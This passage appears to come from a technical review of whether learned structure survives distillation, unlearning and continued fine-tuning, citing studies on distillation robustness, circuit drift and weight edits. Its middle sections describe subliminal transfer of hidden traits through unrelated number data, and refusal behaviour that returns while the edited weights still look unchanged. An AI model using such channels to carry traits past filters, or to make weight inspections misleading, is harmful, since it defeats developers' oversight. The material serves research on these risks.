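Random pairing is harmful, so it is a poor baseline for judging how much good matching helps. Aligning whole layers is a fairer comparison, and matched heads improved on it by 2 or 3 points.

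Wadhwa and colleagues tested separately whether the mechanism transferred, since better accuracy doesn't show that it did. For the 1-billion-parameter student on the box task, the average CKA between matched heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers only. This increase is largely what the loss was designed to achieve, so it is weak evidence by itself. CKA also compares heads' activations before the weights that write them to the residual stream, so two heads could match perfectly on this measure and still send different information to later layers.

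Two other measurements are more informative because the loss doesn't target them. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the relevant box. In three matched student heads, the share of attention on the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers only. The researchers also used path patching, which swaps activations along specific routes, to measure how much each head affects the answer. The rank correlation between these effects in matched teacher and student heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 without the alignment loss.

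Aligning activations therefore seems to bring the student's mechanism somewhat closer to the teacher's. But with a correlation of 0.55, the two mechanisms could still differ considerably, and the patching covered only the first stage of the circuit. The method also requires developers to know the teacher's circuit in advance and to start with a student that already has a weak version of the ability.

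### Forgotten capabilities that stay behind

A student's failure to inherit the teacher's internals can be an advantage. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

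Both students matched the outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that began as a bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. No one could have told from the outputs alone which student still had most of what it needed for Korean.

Developers rarely have a perfectly filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried distilling models after ordinary unlearning. They used three unlearning methods, one of which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text in a random direction. With every method, a randomly initialized student relearned the unwanted material more slowly than its teacher. The student never receives the teacher's edited weights, which still hold the forgotten text, so that rounding them can bring it back.

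The result depended on how well the teacher had forgotten. In an arithmetic experiment, the teacher was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The method that disturbs activations left it with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. Distillation worked less well from that teacher than from one that another method had left with 1.3% and 80%.

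Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from no damage at 0 to complete replacement at 1. More damage made relearning slower but repair costlier. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 points on average.

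Stanton and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting point. A student that starts near the teacher can keep properties that the teacher's outputs don't show, while a student that starts with random weights has to learn everything from those outputs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original set-up, in which a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats generates sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire related traits as well.

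The original explanation relied on shared initial weights. Suppose the student starts at θ₀ and the teacher is at θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. If J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small gradient step on the squared difference then changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap of this change with δ is

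δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever inputs it trains on.

But a student can move towards the teacher without copying the teacher's structure. In the two-weight example, the penalty changed the teacher's weights by (0.9, −0.3), while distillation changed the student's by (0.3, 0.3). The overlap was positive, at 0.18, and the student ended up closer to the teacher. But its second weight rose from 0.3 to 0.6, while the teacher's fell to zero.

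Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require shared initial weights. They fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer a particular animal, had them generate numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students learned from numbers generated by models without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how many percentage points those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

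| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, but again weakly. A shared start therefore made transfer through numbers much stronger but wasn't required. Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they updated all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter, so adapters aren't required either. Most of their detailed tests used models with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

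Some of the signal is visible in the outputs. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's answers. In Pythia, the random numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer, so a slight preference for certain numbers carried much of the trait. In OLMo, they preserved only 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably mattered more.

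Distillation on probabilities gives the student even more information, so filtering the text doesn't filter everything the student learns from. In one experiment, the student wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the teacher's preferred animal, and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preference for the animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models that started from the same weights had no consistent advantage. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

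The unlearning and trait results are compatible. Lee and colleagues' teachers had largely stopped expressing the unwanted capability in their outputs, so a student with random weights had little to learn it from. The animal preference still affected the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated subjects. Any student can pick up a property that affects the teacher's outputs, but it may need to start with some of the teacher's weights to pick up one that doesn't. Unlearning before distillation is therefore safe only to the extent that the teacher's outputs no longer express the unwanted capability, which fits the weaker arithmetic result.

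An interpretable structure is more like the hidden Korean than the love of cats, because another network can usually produce the same outputs without it. A student that starts from random weights would probably lose most of the structure, unless the loss also covered internal activations. None of these studies distilled a teacher trained under an interpretability constraint and then examined the student's circuits. Lee and colleagues came closest, because one of their unlearning methods acts directly on activations, but they tested the students only on performance and on how fast they relearned what the teacher had unlearned. A direct test would distil a constrained and an unconstrained teacher with similar outputs, then apply the same interchange interventions to both students.

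## Further training after the constraint is lifted

Distillation replaces the network, but developers more often keep the one they have and train it further. A company may fine-tune a model for its own customers, or a laboratory may drop a penalty halfway through training. The network may then go through thousands of updates without the constraint before anyone uses it. Whether the structure survives depends on what maintains it during those updates.

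### Drift and active pressure

In the two-weight network y = (w₁ + w₂)x, the penalty on w₂ led to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Once the penalty is removed, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data equally well. The gradient of the loss is zero at (1, 0), so gradient descent leaves the weights there.

But nothing restores the weights after a disturbance either. If w₂ rises from 0 to 0.2, the output becomes 1.2x. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so training lowers each by 0.1, to (0.9, 0.1). The output is right again, but a tenth of it now goes through the second connection. With the penalty still on, w₂ would have returned to zero.

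The structure can wear away through drift, in which small random disturbances add up although training favours no alternative. If each disturbance changes w₁ − w₂ by about 0.01 in a random direction, the typical total change after n disturbances is 0.01√n, which reaches 1 after 10,000.

Gradient descent alone can cause some drift. For a path with two successive weights v and w and an input of 1, infinitely small steps would keep v² − w² constant. A finite step of size η multiplies this difference by 1 − η²e², where e is the error in the output. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) reports gradual changes of this kind in a shallow network trained without regularization.

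Active pressure differs from drift because the new objective rewards a different computation. Weight decay, a small penalty on all the weights, is a mild example that many developers use by default. The penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, so it multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, 100,000 steps shrink the difference from 1 to 0.37 and leave the weights at about 0.68 and 0.31. A developer can limit drift by making fewer or smaller updates, but has to know what the new training rewards to predict the effect of pressure.

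### Two constraints that ended before training did

Two studies test the question directly by lifting a training-only constraint and continuing to train. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) trained encoders, networks that turn recordings of brain activity into features for later tasks. The main objective was to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording, and an added loss term rewarded features useful for classification, such as telling which movement a person was imagining. The encoders learned these features with almost no decline in reconstruction quality.

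After the extra term was removed, further training on reconstruction with the same data erased most of the gain in classification but hardly changed the reconstruction loss. A developer who watched only that loss would have missed the decline in classification.

Another of their experiments helps explain why the features did not last. They scrambled recordings, preserving only the strength of each frequency and the relations between channels. An encoder trained on scrambled recordings reconstructed real ones almost as well as an encoder trained on real ones (0.648 against 0.657, where 1 is perfect). But classifiers trained and tested on scrambled recordings lost most of their ability to identify imagined movements. Reconstruction therefore seems to depend little on the features that the extra term had taught. It is unclear whether these features drifted away or training on reconstruction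 weakly favoured replacing them, since either would leave the loss nearly unchanged.

The other direct test had a better outcome, but only when the constraint ended gradually. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, added a positional bias to the attention scores of small transformers:

score = q·k/√d + g·B

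B is a learned bias with one number for each distance between tokens, and the gate g sets its strength. A second bias, based on token content, made almost no difference. The model had to recall the value that the text had paired with a given key. The table shows accuracy with the gate at zero, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy without the bias |
|---|---|
| Gate learned freely | 0.095 |
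| Gate at zero throughout | 0.091 |
| Gate learned freely, then 2,550 more steps at zero | 0.178 |
| Sudden switch to zero at step 600 | 0.097 |
| Sudden switch to zero at step 1,050 | 0.293 |
| Gradual fade to zero from step 600 to step 1,050 | 0.734 |

With its bias active, the freely trained model scored 0.772, so the gradual fade preserved nearly all of the ability. The sum w + s = t from the section on masks gives some intuition for why. If the constraint supplies g·s and g falls slowly, each step introduces a small error, and training adjusts w to make up the difference. A sudden switch would lead to the same w in this sum, but a transformer has many other arrangements of weights to settle into, and Yang and colleagues argue that a sudden change can push it away from the one that works.

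The circuit also finished forming after the bias had gone. The gate reached zero at about step 1,050. The researchers examined three runs every 300 steps and found that ablating a single head did no noticeable damage until step 1,200, and that no head attended strongly to the correct value until step 1,500. The bias seems to have led training to a point from which the model could build the circuit. An analysis of the constrained network at step 600 would therefore have missed much of the final mechanism, even though the ability survived.

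These models had at most 265,000 parameters, and the pattern doesn't hold for every task. Fading out the bias also worked on a second retrieval task, but on linear regression the model learned a reasonable solution with the gate at zero throughout. The results probably differ from those on brain recordings because recall remained part of the objective after the bias was gone, so training still reinforced the circuit. The reconstruction objective did little to preserve the encoder's classification features.

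### When the behaviour returns and the edit stays

The remaining evidence is only an analogy, because the structures in it didn't come from a training-only constraint. The closest case is an edit that a developer makes directly to a model's weights before someone else fine-tunes it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made such edits to five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a direction d for a behaviour by comparing average activations on two sets of prompts, then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

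W′ = W ± a·ddᵀW

The minus sign weakens the matrix's output along d, and the plus sign strengthens it. One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and a separate one made answers shorter. The researchers then updated all the parameters with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps on a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table gives averages over the five models.

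| Stage | Refusal rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 68.6 |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, ranging from 44% in one Llama model to all of it in SOLAR-10.7B. Reinforcement learning removed 2%. The edit that shortened answers mostly lasted, although two models lost much of its effect under supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly the training data oppose each edit, because the instruction data contain refusals but few examples that directly oppose short answers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of refusals to test it.

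They also warn against comparing the two training methods, which used different data and settings. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* does argue that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning, because its updates stay closer to the original model's behaviour.

Further training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit to the weights, even where the behaviour returned. The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the original strength along d returned. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but those changes were almost at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed.

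A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has 100 parallel connections, and the first carries the whole output with a weight of 1. An edit sets that weight to zero. If the network is then trained to reproduce the old output, all 100 weights receive the same gradient, and each rises to 0.01. This fully restores the output, but the edited weight has regained only 1% of its original value. Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism in their language models, so this is only one way to get the same pattern.

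Checking only the edited weights would have shown the edit nearly intact in all 20 fine-tuned models, including SOLAR, whose refusal rate had returned to 0.62 from an original 0.60. The check would be just as misleading if the developer had edited out a harmful trait, so developers have to measure the behaviour again after the last round of training.

Monitoring activations along d may not be enough either. Glass and colleagues suspect that d no longer controls the restored behaviour, but they did not test this by steering along it again. Preventative steering raises a similar problem because its effect is also in the weights, but there is no known edit to inspect.

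### Circuits that move

Researchers sometimes find a circuit and then confine later training to its components, assuming that the circuit will stay in those components. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and repeatedly searching for circuits during fine-tuning. They calculated circuit distance by summing how much each connection's effect on the output had changed.

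Circuits moved even on examples that the model had answered correctly from the start. Their attention components moved by 0.80 to 1.06 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks the model did poorly at first. MLP components generally moved less. On arithmetic, updating only the original circuit's components gave about the same accuracy as updating the same number of random ones. Using the circuit from an already fine-tuned copy worked better, which suggests that the choice of components mattered but the original circuit no longer identified the right ones. The original circuit helped somewhat more with unlearning biology facts, which depends more on MLPs.

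Some of the measured movement may be noise. On the examples answered correctly from the start, circuits found in the same model from two different samples of the same data had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 to 0.85 for attention. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active together in Qwen3-1.7B and compared the 10,000 strongest links before and after a short fine-tuning run. The fine-tuned model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, but two runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Rebuilding the links for the same model on a different type of processor moved them by about as much as changing the seed.

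Supervised fine-tuning therefore had a real effect in that experiment, but more than half of the raw distance could have come from chance. With preference optimization, a second training method, the distance was barely distinguishable from the distance between reruns. The researchers also do not conclude from the distance that the mechanism changed, because their causal tests gave inconsistent results.

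The movement can be much larger when the objective changes. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary language models, which predict each token from the text before it, with versions that other developers had retrained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For each task, Kong et al. kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effect.

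On indirect object identification, which a model can solve from the earlier text alone, Qwen2.5-7B and its diffusion version shared about 320 of these connections. Ablating the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating as many random unshared ones left it at 92.4%, so the minority that stayed was important. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the two shared only about 16 connections. The average layer of the important components fell from 16.5 to 4.8, and accuracy rose from 23.6% to 47.7%. This looks like active pressure, since the new training apparently rewarded a computation that suits the task better. However, the retraining changed the objective, the data and the way the model generates text, and any of these could be the cause.

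Even the measures of location don't always agree. When filling in missing phrases, the same two models shared about 370 connections, more than on the indirect-object task, but the average layer still fell from 13.7 to 3.8. A component list compiled before further training can also become incomplete, because that training may create new specialized attention heads, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports for reasoning models.

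### Location, function and behaviour

Other studies emphasize how much a model retains. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) gave fine-tuned models the intermediate activations that their original versions produced on the same input, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. The models largely went back to their original behaviour and usually still wrote fluently. This happened with both wanted changes, such as safety training, and unwanted ones, such as emergent misalignment. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect in the cases they tested, and activations from unrelated text produced gibberish.

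This can be consistent with the evidence that circuits move, because the studies measured different things. Chen, Chen and colleagues and Kong and colleagues mostly measured which connections matter for a task. Sharma and Trivedi measured what later layers do with a given activation. Glass and colleagues measured both behaviour and the state of the edited weights. In the example with 100 connections, the computation moved to entirely different connections, but the behaviour returned to what it had been. Fine-tuning can also change the signals that later layers receive without changing how those layers would process the old ones.

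Sharma and Trivedi's result doesn't show where the fine-tuned behaviour is stored, because the change may lie in the layers before the swap, or the later layers may be unable to override what the original activations contain. When the researchers swapped activations in the opposite direction, some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of persistence. The researchers compared the activations of original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and the average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models. The traces also affected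 the fine-tuned models' predictions, which got worse on the fine-tuning data when the researchers replaced the activations along the trace's direction with the original model's.

But the researchers measured the traces right after the narrow fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the traces would last through another stage of training. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning made the subject hard to identify, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Later training on varied data might therefore erase the traces.

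The same swap of activations could test a structure that came from a training-only constraint. A researcher would save the constrained network, train a copy further without the constraint, and then give the copy the saved network's activations. If this restored the intended computation, the layers after the swap could still carry it out. This result would not be enough to show that the structure survived, because the deployed network never receives those activations.
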